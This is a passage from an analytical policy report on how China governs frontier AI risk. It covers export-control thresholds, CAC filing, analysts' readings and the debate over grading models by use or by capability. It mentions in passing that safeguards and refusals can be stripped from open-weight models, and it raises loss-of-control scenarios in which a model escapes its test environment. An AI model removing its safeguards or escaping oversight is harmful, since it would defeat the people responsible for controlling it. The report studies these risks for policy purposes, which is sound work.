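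The safeguards may not last. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly and easily remove them from open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and can keep that requirement as long as they like. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, GrizzlyBear5678 complained in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* that GLM-5.3 took safety too far. Even if many users agree, this is weak evidence that the model is safe, because a determined attacker would first remove any safeguards that got in the way.

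Z.AI may also have had the government in mind. In early July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026). A short, well-publicised delay would have been a good way to show officials that developers could manage the risk themselves. There is no evidence that anyone ordered the delay.

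Much less is known about Moonshot's decision. Concordia AI reported on October 29 that Kimi "curbs cyber offense". Moonshot could have done this by changing its terms of use, filtering requests or training the model to refuse them. The first two would affect only people who use Moonshot's own service. Training could also restrict the model if the company later publishes its weights, at least until someone trains the refusals away.

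None of these measures would affect copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded. Moonshot had planned to publish the full weights by July 27, according to Scientific American, three months before the reported curbs. Lawfare describes K3 as an open-weight model and cites a joint American and British evaluation that put it roughly level with American frontier models from six months earlier. The curbs are therefore least likely to affect the most capable users, who can run such a large model on their own hardware.

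### The export controls

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) explains that nobody may export the technologies in the first part under any circumstances. The second, much longer part lists restricted technologies, which exporters can apply for a licence to export.

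On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of controlled technologies. They took comments until November 15. The Foreign Trade Law directs the commerce ministry to draw up such lists with other departments, which gives the ministries a legal basis for these controls. The CAC would need a similar legal basis to set a domestic capability threshold.

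The proposal for AI includes the following entries, according to the Ministry of Commerce's published answers to reporters and an article in the magazine *South Reviews* (南风窗):

| Technology | What triggers the control | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | The data | Ban |
| Large models trained on "important data" | The data | Licence |
| Core technology of large models | At least 10^26 operations of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Licence |
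| Agent technology | For example, planning at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents or using at least 200 outside tools, with minimum success rates | Licence |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Performance and setting together | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | The ability itself | Licence |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | The ability itself | Ban |

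The catalogue's two parts work rather like grades, though it isn't a risk scale, and they come closer to capturing frontier models than any official risk tier does. The third row applies to a model's core technology, whether or not anyone has built a product on it. It covers technology that meets any one of its three conditions, even if the technology scores low on the others. If the ministries adopt the draft, the licence requirement will be binding.

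The Ministry of Commerce justifies the entry on malicious code in language close to that of AI safety: the technology could be used against critical infrastructure, it could do great harm in the hands of non-state groups, and AI must stay under human control. The entry's scope is less clear. Almost any strong coding model can write some malware, so the entry, read broadly, would ban the export of most frontier models. But the ministry says that the vast majority of AI technology will remain free to export. The entry therefore probably targets specialised tools and might not cover a general model with the same ability.

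Controls on agents still depend heavily on the setting. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a state-media commentary account, explains that the same technology can move from the restricted part to the banned part if it is mainly for a highly sensitive use. It concludes that how strictly a technology is controlled should depend on where it is used and whom it serves. This approach adds the logic of application-based grading to a performance threshold.

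#### What the thresholds miss

GLM-5.3 shows that a model's size can be a poor measure of its danger. It has about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3, yet it performs near the frontier on coding benchmarks, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Z.AI started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and greatly extended the later stages of training. Of the Chinese models, GLM-5.3 is the one whose hacking skills most worried its own developer, but it would fall well below the parameter threshold. It might still need a licence because of its rank or the computation used to train it.

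In *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Chan (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. *South Reviews* adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 to that group and puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro below that threshold, at 1.6 trillion, but in the world's top ten. The draft's explanation doesn't make clear who would compile the top-ten ranking, and developers could easily disagree about which benchmarks should count.

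The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This suits a rule meant to protect a national lead much better than one meant for safety, since a model is just as dangerous after rivals overtake it.

Commercial motives seem to have played a large part. *South Reviews* traces the policy to Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the deal in April 2026. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, however, interprets the July talks as a sign of growing concern about the hacking abilities of Chinese models. It notes that the US Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's latest products in June for that reason and later lifted them. Both motives are plausible, and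 the draft contains entries that fit each.

#### The exemption for open models

The controls would deliberately allow companies to publish model weights and sell online access, which is their largest gap. A company that publishes the weights of a restricted model would get an automatic licence, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Selling access online, through an app or a programming interface, would not count as exporting the model. A foreign hacker could therefore download a restricted model whose weights had been published, or pay to use one online. A supplier would still need a licence to give a foreign company a private copy of unpublished weights.

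A temporary registration requirement has applied since the day of the announcement and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They mainly submit information about the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. They don't have to submit any safety test results.

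Yuyuan Tantian reports that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered, published models, and licensed them abroad. This was meant to reassure companies, and it probably did. It also suggests that registration gives officials a record of what leaves the country but little time to examine it.

The controls could become much stricter without a change in the law. Once the catalogue covers a model, publishing its weights requires a licence, even if the ministry grants it automatically. Officials could stop granting licences automatically for models above a certain level of hacking skill and review those releases one by one. They considered stronger measures in July, so they presumably know they could do this.

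### Filing as a release gate

China may already have another way to stop a dangerous model. Compliance Week's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) puts the idea in its title, which refers to Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability. The argument from the filing rules would go roughly as follows:

1. A developer of a strong general model will usually want to offer it to the Chinese public, which requires a filing and a security assessment.
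2. CAC officials can ask for more information, find faults in the paperwork or simply take their time.
3. The CAC has now warned publicly about catastrophic risks, so its officials have a reason to ask about them.
4. The developer depends on the CAC's goodwill for this product and every later one, and will probably cooperate.

Each step is plausible, and a company would be unwise to insist that an unhappy regulator follow the rules exactly. But the CAC's formal power is weak because it has to accept a complete filing. To stop a filing, an official would have to call it incomplete or rely on informal pressure.

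The official would also need to know that the model was dangerous, but the filing tests don't measure hacking skill. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities still focused mainly on information security and content, not catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The visit it describes preceded the CAC's September warning, so priorities may have shifted since, but the filing tests haven't changed in response.

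According to the same account, Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, not as a research priority of their own. This partly supports the release-gate argument, because developers used to following instructions would probably run a hacking test if the CAC asked for one. Until then, most have little reason to run the test and hand over the results. Z.AI published its scores, but the CAC can't count on every developer to do so.

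The most serious problem is which releases go through the gate. A developer with a strong hacking model has several options, and filing covers only one of them:

| What the developer does | Filing with the CAC | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China | Required | None |
| Sells online access only to customers abroad | None | None |
| Publishes the weights | None | Registration now; automatic licence under the draft |
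| Gives a foreign company a private copy | None | Registration now; licence under the draft if the model is restricted |
| Uses the model only inside the company | None | None |

Filing covers the version of a model that the developer can control best. If the CAC had delayed the chatbot version of GLM-5.3 for a month, Z.AI could still have published the weights on schedule, so the delay would barely have hindered attackers. Filing also doesn't cover internal use, which is when a model could break out of a test environment.

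### Whether discretion can do the work of a tier

The best argument for discretion is speed. The ministries made registration compulsory on the same day they asked the public to comment on the thresholds. TC260, by contrast, took almost ten months from inviting drafters to publishing a first draft of its grades for AI applications, and models improve a great deal in that time. An official with discretion can also respond to evidence that a fixed threshold would miss, such as the hacking scores of a model with relatively few parameters.

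Even the written thresholds have been hard to keep current. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the drafters had repeatedly adjusted the AI entries over several months to follow developments in the industry. A numerical capability tier would need the same attention every year, and an outdated threshold could be worse than a sensible official's judgment.

The first argument against discretion is that it makes decisions hard to predict. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how the leadership sees the country's technological position and its economy. Officials with discretion would probably follow the same cycle. They might hold back a fairly harmless model in a strict year and approve a dangerous one when the leadership wanted growth. Developers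 also couldn't tell in advance which test results would block a launch, so careful developers might delay too much, while those more willing to take risks might not delay at all.

Discretion is also very hard for outsiders to check. If the CAC quietly approved a model that could help with cyberattacks, outsiders wouldn't know whether it had asked about that risk. With a published threshold, an independent laboratory could test the model and show that it belonged in a higher tier. Outsiders can't do this even for Z.AI's fairly open decision, because they have the scores but no standard to compare them with.

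Official discretion can partly replace a tier, because it can stop or delay a particular model once someone in authority is worried about it, perhaps faster than a formal rule could. But it doesn't ensure that anyone tests the model in the first place. In 2026, the only known test of dangerous abilities behind a Chinese restriction was one that a company chose to run on its own model. A tier would make such tests routine, including for developers who would rather not run them.

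Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the Chinese government may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) to balance the risks and benefits of open models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars, with measures ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The strictest level would restrict models, including open-weight ones, because of their capability. But those models would remain available within China, where the developer's staff and customers could still misuse them or lose control of them.

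## How analysts outside China read the record

Foreign analysts disagree about what China's AI documents show. Some see the country moving towards regulating frontier risk. Others see real concern but little institutional power to act on it, or a state still focused mainly on controlling content. Much of the press coverage in September 2026 described a government that considers AI powerful but expects to be able to govern it. Analysts sometimes support more than one of these readings, because a document can show new concern about weapons without showing that anyone will act on it.

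### A move towards frontier risk

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reviewed version 2.0 of TC260's framework in detail in October 2025, and their assessment was mostly favourable. They saw "a significant evolution" in the risks it covered. They thought its passage on weapons might be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge during training. They also called the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models.

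Sheehan and Singer were less impressed by TC260's remedies. TC260 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from base models. Sheehan and Singer called this "unsatisfying", and it does seem aimed at a different problem, since a criminal can misuse a model that has no flaws. They found the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", though they thought sector regulators could adapt it.

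Most of what these analysts count as progress is in the framework's list of risks and countermeasures. They also present the grading rubric as an advance, but discuss it only briefly. Their reading therefore supports the claim that TC260 worries more about weapons than it used to. It doesn't support the claim that a model with weapons knowledge would get a higher grade, nor do the analysts say it would.

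Sheehan and Singer also considered whether TC260 wrote the framework mainly for foreigners, in which case its passages on catastrophe might be little more than diplomacy. Both versions came with official English translations, and TC260 linked the first to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience was in China. This seems right, and it makes the framework better evidence of what regulators may do next.

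Other hopeful readings rely more on statements by prominent people. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of extinction in both the short and long term. His statement is good evidence that some well-connected Chinese scientists take the danger seriously, but it does not bear directly on any grade.

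Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites the "self-accelerating" trend that TC260 describes in version 3.0. Thorbecke argues that the United States and China should slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. However, TC260 gives this warning in the preface and does not connect it to the appendix on grading.

### Concern with little power behind it

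In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. The same three analysts were less enthusiastic in a later article for AI Frontiers, which found that the association had no dedicated staff or budget and no Chinese-language website.

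CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and so far it has mostly represented China abroad. Its founding document mentions "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. These could work as capability triggers, but the association isn't set up to do much testing or policy work of its own. In a 2024 decision, the Communist Party's leadership had called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers expected to become a domestic institute for testing frontier models. Elmgren, Singer and Guest concluded that frontier safety came second to development and growth, and that CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action".

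Their assessment dates from 2025. Zhou Bowen, one of the association's leaders, now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so the association may influence standards even though it has no budget of its own.

Newer work also finds that the people most worried about frontier risk have little power. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American policy organisation, Channing Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the Chinese debate control against speed. Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the industry ministry and the state planning agency on the side of speed. The latter two are central to a plan to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A smaller community, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, works on frontier risk but has far less authority.

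Lee argues that the most immediate constraint on a Chinese company is usually the fear of a content violation that could jeopardise its business, not a future capability threshold. This matches the filing rules, which require thorough testing for forbidden content and none for skill with pathogens. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, which is a partial exception, but no state risk tier required the delay.

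Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe the rules in similar terms. In their introduction to TC260's draft content-safety standard, they conclude that it "primarily focuses" on material the Party finds objectionable, with examples ranging from criticism of the Party's monopoly on power to pornography, defamation and copyright infringement. This description is accurate about what the standard leaves out but could mislead a hurried reader, since only eight of the final standard's 31 risks fall under "socialist core values" and many governments restrict some of the rest. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft standard on training data, explains in its introduction that "safety" includes both people's physical safety and the censorship of content that shows China in an unflattering light.

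China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that standards issued in the name of AI safety encode the Party's system of information control, and that parts of the official view of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This is a serious objection to copying the Chinese rules, but it doesn't settle whether the same regulatory system could later test whether models help people build weapons, since a regulator that censors information may also be concerned about pathogens.

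### A technology the state expects to govern

According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times in September 2026, Beijing considers the escape of advanced AI from human oversight serious enough to plan for. The report cites three pieces of evidence, none of which is a risk grade: the loss-of-control scenarios in TC260's framework, Xi Jinping's statement that AI should "always remain under human control", and the guidelines on agents. Channel NewsAsia published a report under the same headline, whose summary says Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology".

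Other journalists describe this confidence more bluntly. Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes officials as "obsessed with state control and adoption" and says they want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

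If officials think they can shut down any dangerous system, they have less reason to grade models before release. But a blackout in China would not stop copies of an open-weight model running abroad. This reading may explain why China grades AI by application, but it doesn't show that officials' confidence is justified.

Chinese officials rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" in the same month that TC260 published version 3.0. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), attributes the refusal to sovereignty, because Beijing regards AI as a core national capability. The refusal does not show that Beijing dismisses the risks, since a government could reject a pause led by American companies and still impose its own capability thresholds.

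Experts interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) disagree about how much Chinese companies care about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sheehan thinks American observers fit every new result into a story about AGI, whereas China's political leaders don't start from that conclusion. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, and that they expect to borrow American solutions to alignment and security problems. Thompson also quotes an essay by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI developing through robots and contact with the physical world.

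Both views could be right, since the leaders and the companies may think differently. This difference matters for risk grading because a regulator who looks at applications would probably notice a dangerous factory robot but could miss a model that improves itself inside a laboratory.

### Readings of the grades

Few analysts address the grades directly. Zhang and colleagues do, but most of them work at Chinese universities, so theirs isn't purely an outside view. They see current measures as a foundation for capability thresholds and report a test that comes closer to such a threshold than most official work does. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology evaluated 15 code-generating models from Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen and found two to be high risk. The academy was concerned, among other things, about how often non-professionals succeeded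 in using the models to generate complete attack code.

The think tank's rating applies to models instead of applications, and it measures how much a model helps users develop cyber weapons. But a think tank's label does not oblige developers to do anything, so the developer of a "high risk" model could presumably continue as before.

China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026) gives the fullest commercial reading of the July draft. It takes the draft's five risk domains as a sign that regulators are thinking well beyond conventional cybersecurity. It also compares the draft with version 2.0 of the framework, which it wrongly credits with adding loss of control. That comparison covers only the list of risks, so it can't show that the five grades respond to a dangerous capability. The paper thinks regulators may attach stricter duties to higher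 grades, but those duties would fall on applications.

AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight new standards for AI agents, six of them for the next one to two years. One of the six would again classify applications, in this case by the security of agent applications. Concordia AI finds that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, but sees some concern about loss of control in its measures for limiting agents' autonomy and letting people intervene.

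Much English-language analysis depends on translations, summaries and research by Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and shouldn't be counted as a Western source. Concordia AI also takes part in the events it describes, and co-wrote the framework with red and yellow lines that SCSP and AI Frontiers both cite as evidence of Chinese work on frontier risk. This doesn't make its reporting unreliable, and its publication AI Safety in China openly described what the emergency response guide leaves out. But when several foreign analysts agree, they may be drawing on the same small group in Beijing.

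### Disputes about the text and about the future

Reading the documents can settle some of these disagreements, such as when loss of control entered the framework. The summary published with Thorbecke's column describes TC260 as warning that AI "may show" a self-accelerating trend. TC260's Chinese preface uses the firmer 已显现, meaning the trend has already appeared.

The word 安全 causes more lasting confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". The content-safety standard's own English title uses "security". CSET's translators usually chose "safety" because they thought the text dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. Lee argues that the double meaning blurs the boundaries between frontier risk, public safety and regime security. An English reader who sees "AI safety standard" may therefore expect tests for catastrophic risk, which are outside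 the document's stated scope.

Analysts who agree on what a text says can also emphasise different parts of it. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, highlighted the threat to China's political regime, as Lee did. Reuters highlighted Chen's warning that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger Chinese infrastructure. That warning is about what particular models can do, but it concerns foreign models, which a Chinese grade for domestic developers wouldn't cover.

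Most of the remaining dispute is about what Chinese regulators will do. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, Sheehan describes asking people involved in version 2.0 what its new safety passages meant. They replied that the subject was on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought about it. If so, the texts can't reveal a settled plan, because there may not have been one. Several forecasts are specific enough to compare with what has happened since:

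| Forecast | Who made it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| China will turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would | Sheehan and Singer, October 2025 | The draft grading standard would be voluntary; TC260 plans a mandatory one for agents |
| Content control will stay foremost | Sheehan and Singer, October 2025 | The filing tests still focus on content |
| Officials will test for more than political content once Chinese models pose a serious cyber threat | Jordan Schneider in ChinaTalk, May 2026 | Z.AI tested its own model in August; no official requirement is known |
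| A broad crackdown on AI risks will come, as it did for internet companies | Julian Gewirtz in ChinaTalk, May 2026 | Draft export controls, but no general crackdown |
| Proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain traction | Alvin Wang Graylin for Asia Society, summer 2026 | TC260 expanded its warnings; China and the United States agreed to a channel for AI incidents |

The record is too short to decide between these forecasts. It best fits Sheehan and Singer's forecast about content, while Graylin's already looks a little too pessimistic, at least about what officials are willing to discuss. But Singer and Sheehan themselves caution, in their 2025 study of policy cycles for the Carnegie Endowment, that Beijing's moves have become harder than ever to predict.

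Analysts also disagree about which danger China would set a threshold for first. Graylin expects Chinese officials to be more open to cooperating against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than to proposals about loss of control. Sheehan finds China more sceptical of the biological and chemical threat than the United States. His explanation, which he calls "half-baked", is that Chinese leaders feel less exposed to foreign terrorists. Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, rejects this, arguing that the Party constantly prepares for the worst. He thinks the Party is less concerned because of its assumptions about how much AI adds to what attackers can already do. If he is right, a convincing test showing that AI helps attackers build such weapons might change officials' minds, but if Sheehan is right, officials could still see the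 threat as mainly a problem for other countries.

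## The argument that grading by application is enough, and the replies to it

Chinese legal scholars have reasons for grading AI by use that don't depend on how vulnerable to terrorism the leadership feels. They call the approach 场景化规制 (scenario-based regulation). Ding Xiaodong (2024), of Renmin University's law school, makes one of the clearest cases for it in *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The legal regulation of AI risk").

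Ding argues that the EU's AI Act went wrong by trying to fit every AI risk into one system, which left it with unscientific and rigid grades. Ding thinks China should instead regulate risk within each industry, using existing legal relationships. The rules would apply to whoever puts AI to use, or to the product that contains it. If a company's AI injured someone, the victim could seek compensation under tort law.

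Ding would let developers mostly regulate themselves, but would have the state regulate AI systems and their providers where national security or major public safety is at stake. A model that could help someone start an epidemic would surely qualify. So even this defence of scenario-based regulation allows for a capability trigger, although someone would still have to decide which models are that dangerous.

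Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI legislation: EU experience and China's path"), take a similar position. They want regulation to adjust to the scenario but also to set a clear safety bottom line. The rest of the argument has to be pieced together from several writers, some of whom accept only part of it.

### Harm arises in use

A model stored on a server harms nobody until someone runs it. Han Xuzhi similarly argues in the 2024 Beihang symposium that law can govern only what people do, not a technology itself. Han concludes that an AI law should cover the development, supply and use of AI products and services.

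Li Zewei, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing reach a similar view through an analogy with ecology in *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The damage a pollutant does depends on how much of it living things are exposed to. Li, Qi and Fang treat generative AI as the pollutant and assess how faithful its output is, how far infrastructure and users have come to depend on it, and how well the government can manage it. Only the first of these is about the system itself. When they tried the framework on AI for clinical assistance, one risk that stood out was "informal penetration" (presumably doctors using unapproved tools), which testing the model alone would not reveal.

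This is a good argument for looking at use, but it doesn't show that use is enough. Qi and Fang also worked on *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which traces the risks of language models to both their internal complexity and their interaction with the outside world.

The hardest case for the use-based view is a model that only its developer runs. The Fudan University report *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"; Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in its first month of closed testing, found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and software around the world, faster than people could repair them. The model had no public users, but a thief who copied it, or an agent that escaped its restrictions, could have used the same skill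 for attacks.

A defender of grading by use could reply that internal testing is also a use. Han's principle allows this, because he wants the law to cover AI from development onwards, whereas the EU's rules start when a system goes on the market or into service. But Han also defends an exemption for pure research, which would still leave a gap. A developer may not decide whether to sell a model until it has seen what the model can do, and it may prefer to keep a very capable one for its own research. The exemption would then apply at the stage when a dangerous ability first appears.

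Regulators might learn of the danger anyway. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes an interview in which Zhang Linghan, who led the 2024 scholars' draft law, discusses how China oversees frontier AI. China doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its faults, and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". This could work reasonably well in a country with few frontier laboratories, all of which depend on official goodwill. But this arrangement, like official discretion, doesn't require anyone to run the tests.

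### A general model has no fixed purpose

*人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* (Chen Bing and Dong Siyan, 2025), a paper on competition policy, defines a general-purpose model as a base that can serve many fields. Any single grade for such a base would be wrong for most of its uses. For example, a grade strict enough for a hospital would be too strict for a homework helper.

The legal problems also vary with the use. In the symposium, Zheng Zhifeng points out that self-driving cars raise questions about liability for accidents, facial recognition about data, and generative AI about copyright. Lawmakers can write sensible rules for each without first agreeing on how dangerous the underlying model is.

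However, the lack of a fixed purpose is also the best reason to examine the model itself. Once a developer releases a model with open weights, people can use it for any application, and most of them will never tell a regulator what they use it for. Under TC260's draft method, such a model gets no grade until someone builds an application on it. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Xi of Jilin University warns that models with their safety training removed can make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

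Grading by use falls short even when companies that build on someone else's model obey the law. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) explains why in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance"). These companies often don't know what data went into the model or how it works inside. They can add filters or an outside knowledge base, but they can't effectively guard against risks in the model itself.

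Han answers that publishers can't control what others do with an open model. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) ("AI risk governance report") adds the practical objection that governments can easily write rules for open models but will struggle to enforce them, because the models circulate worldwide. Both points are much stronger after release than before it, when one company still holds the parameters and its national regulator can require tests or delay publication.

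Another reply is that Chinese restrictions would achieve little if people could download an equally capable model from elsewhere. But if the strongest open model is Chinese, a Chinese threshold could, at least for a while, keep people from getting a capability that no other open model offers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June.

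Liu Xuerong (2024) takes a middle position in *From illegal to legal*, dividing generative AI into foundation models, specialised models and services, and proposing different regulation for each layer. The provider of a hospital chatbot would be responsible for its advice to patients, while the developer of the underlying model would be responsible for the model. Duties covering dangerous capabilities would fit naturally at the foundation-model layer, and regulators could continue to grade services by use.

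### Sector regulators know their own risks

TC260's framework already leaves grading to sector regulators, and the argument for this is that they know which errors matter in their own fields. *Scenario-based Governance for Generative AI Large Models* (Chen Ling and Kong Wenhao, 2026) uses medical models as its case study and presents governance by scenario as a new trend in adapting regulation to AI. In the symposium, Cheng Ying of CAICT recommends separate laws for fields such as healthcare and self-driving cars, and a general AI law that sets only broad principles.

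Grading by application seems to be enough for most AI products. A central AI office would need years to learn what a drug regulator already knows, and it would probably still make worse decisions about medical devices.

Grading by application breaks down for abilities that anyone could misuse, which belong to no sector. Yao and colleagues give the example of researchers who, in 2022, altered an AI system for medical research to produce toxic molecules. Within hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A medical regulator would have judged the original system by how well it helped to find treatments, and might well have approved it.

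Cheng recognises part of the problem, citing a British government white paper which found that general models cover too many fields to fit within any one regulator's remit. Cheng wants China's AI law to leave room for central coordination. This would at least give someone the job of asking about weapons, but a coordinating body that only passes on the views of sector regulators would miss the same risks they do.

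Another reply is that the state already controls dangerous pathogens and punishes hacking, whatever tools the offender uses. Those laws may do more to prevent an attack than any rule about AI, but they work best when few people have the skills to break them. If a model gives those skills to many more people, the same laws have to stop many more attempts, and a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic.

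### Measures of capability age quickly

In 2024 Cheng noted that the US government's disclosure requirement then covered only models more capable than GPT-4. That was a reasonable way to mark the frontier. Two years later, CAISI found that anyone could download a model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. A Chinese statute that had copied the GPT-4 threshold would now cover models far below the frontier.

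Computing thresholds have a similar problem, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. The pace of change also led Zhou Hui's group to choose a negative list over grades. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), Zhang Linghan (2024) argues more generally that the law should allow for uncertainty and that lawmakers should complete the system step by step.

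But an application-based system also needs regular updating, because its scenarios go out of date. Yao and colleagues list the separate rules or guidelines that China has issued for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, human-like companions and agents. Regulators had to write something new each time the industry invented another kind of product, and such updates tend to come after the product is already popular.

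Capability thresholds that describe a specific harm would also last much longer than those that compare models. "More capable than GPT-4" goes out of date as soon as the field moves on, but helping a novice make a biological weapon is just as harmful however many models can do it. The tests for such abilities do go out of date. In late 2025, Chinese researchers tried seven frontier models on PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tasks, and none could get past real defences such as a web application firewall, according to AI Safety in China. They concluded that the models didn't yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. By the following August, Z.AI was delaying GLM-5.3 because of its hacking skill.

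Defenders of grading by use can fairly cite this as evidence that test results go out of date. It is also a reason to test every major release, because a regulator who relied on the 2025 result would have missed the change.

Administrative law offers a way to combine a stable rule with changing tests. Song Hualin (2025) of Nankai University describes it in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, a paper on the legal basis for grading risks of any kind. Legislators would define the tiers broadly, and agencies would write and revise the detailed criteria through procedures that keep them reasonable. High-risk activities could require a licence or be banned, while low-risk ones might require only filing or disclosure. Song warns that any set of indicators captures only part of a risk. This limitation applies to both hacking tests and user counts.

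### Early limits burden a developing industry

In the symposium, Zhang Linghan quotes the line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and says China, as a leading chaser, should leave its companies room for error. Xu and Zhang Limei worry that 泛安全化 (treating everything as a security matter) could harm innovation. Cheng adds that small companies often know little about the existing rules, so identical duties could give large companies a competitive advantage.

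These are good reasons not to impose heavy duties on the whole industry. They are weaker reasons to oppose a threshold set at the frontier, which would affect only the few developers able to train frontier models. A high threshold would even suit Cheng's aim of sparing most of the industry, provided regulators didn't later lower it to cover ordinary models.

The argument for waiting also depends on someone being able to remedy the harm later. Tort law suits a chatbot that gives one patient bad advice, because the patient can sue and the company can pay. But no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a company little extra reason to be careful once the possible damage far exceeds its assets. In the later essay that AI Safety in China summarises, Zhou Hui argues that the risks are systemic, so China cannot develop AI first and regulate it afterwards.

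Ding could reply that he means compensation after the fact for ordinary harms, since he keeps state regulation for matters of major public safety. Both sides would then accept early intervention for catastrophic risks and differ mainly on how much evidence of danger the state needs before it steps in.

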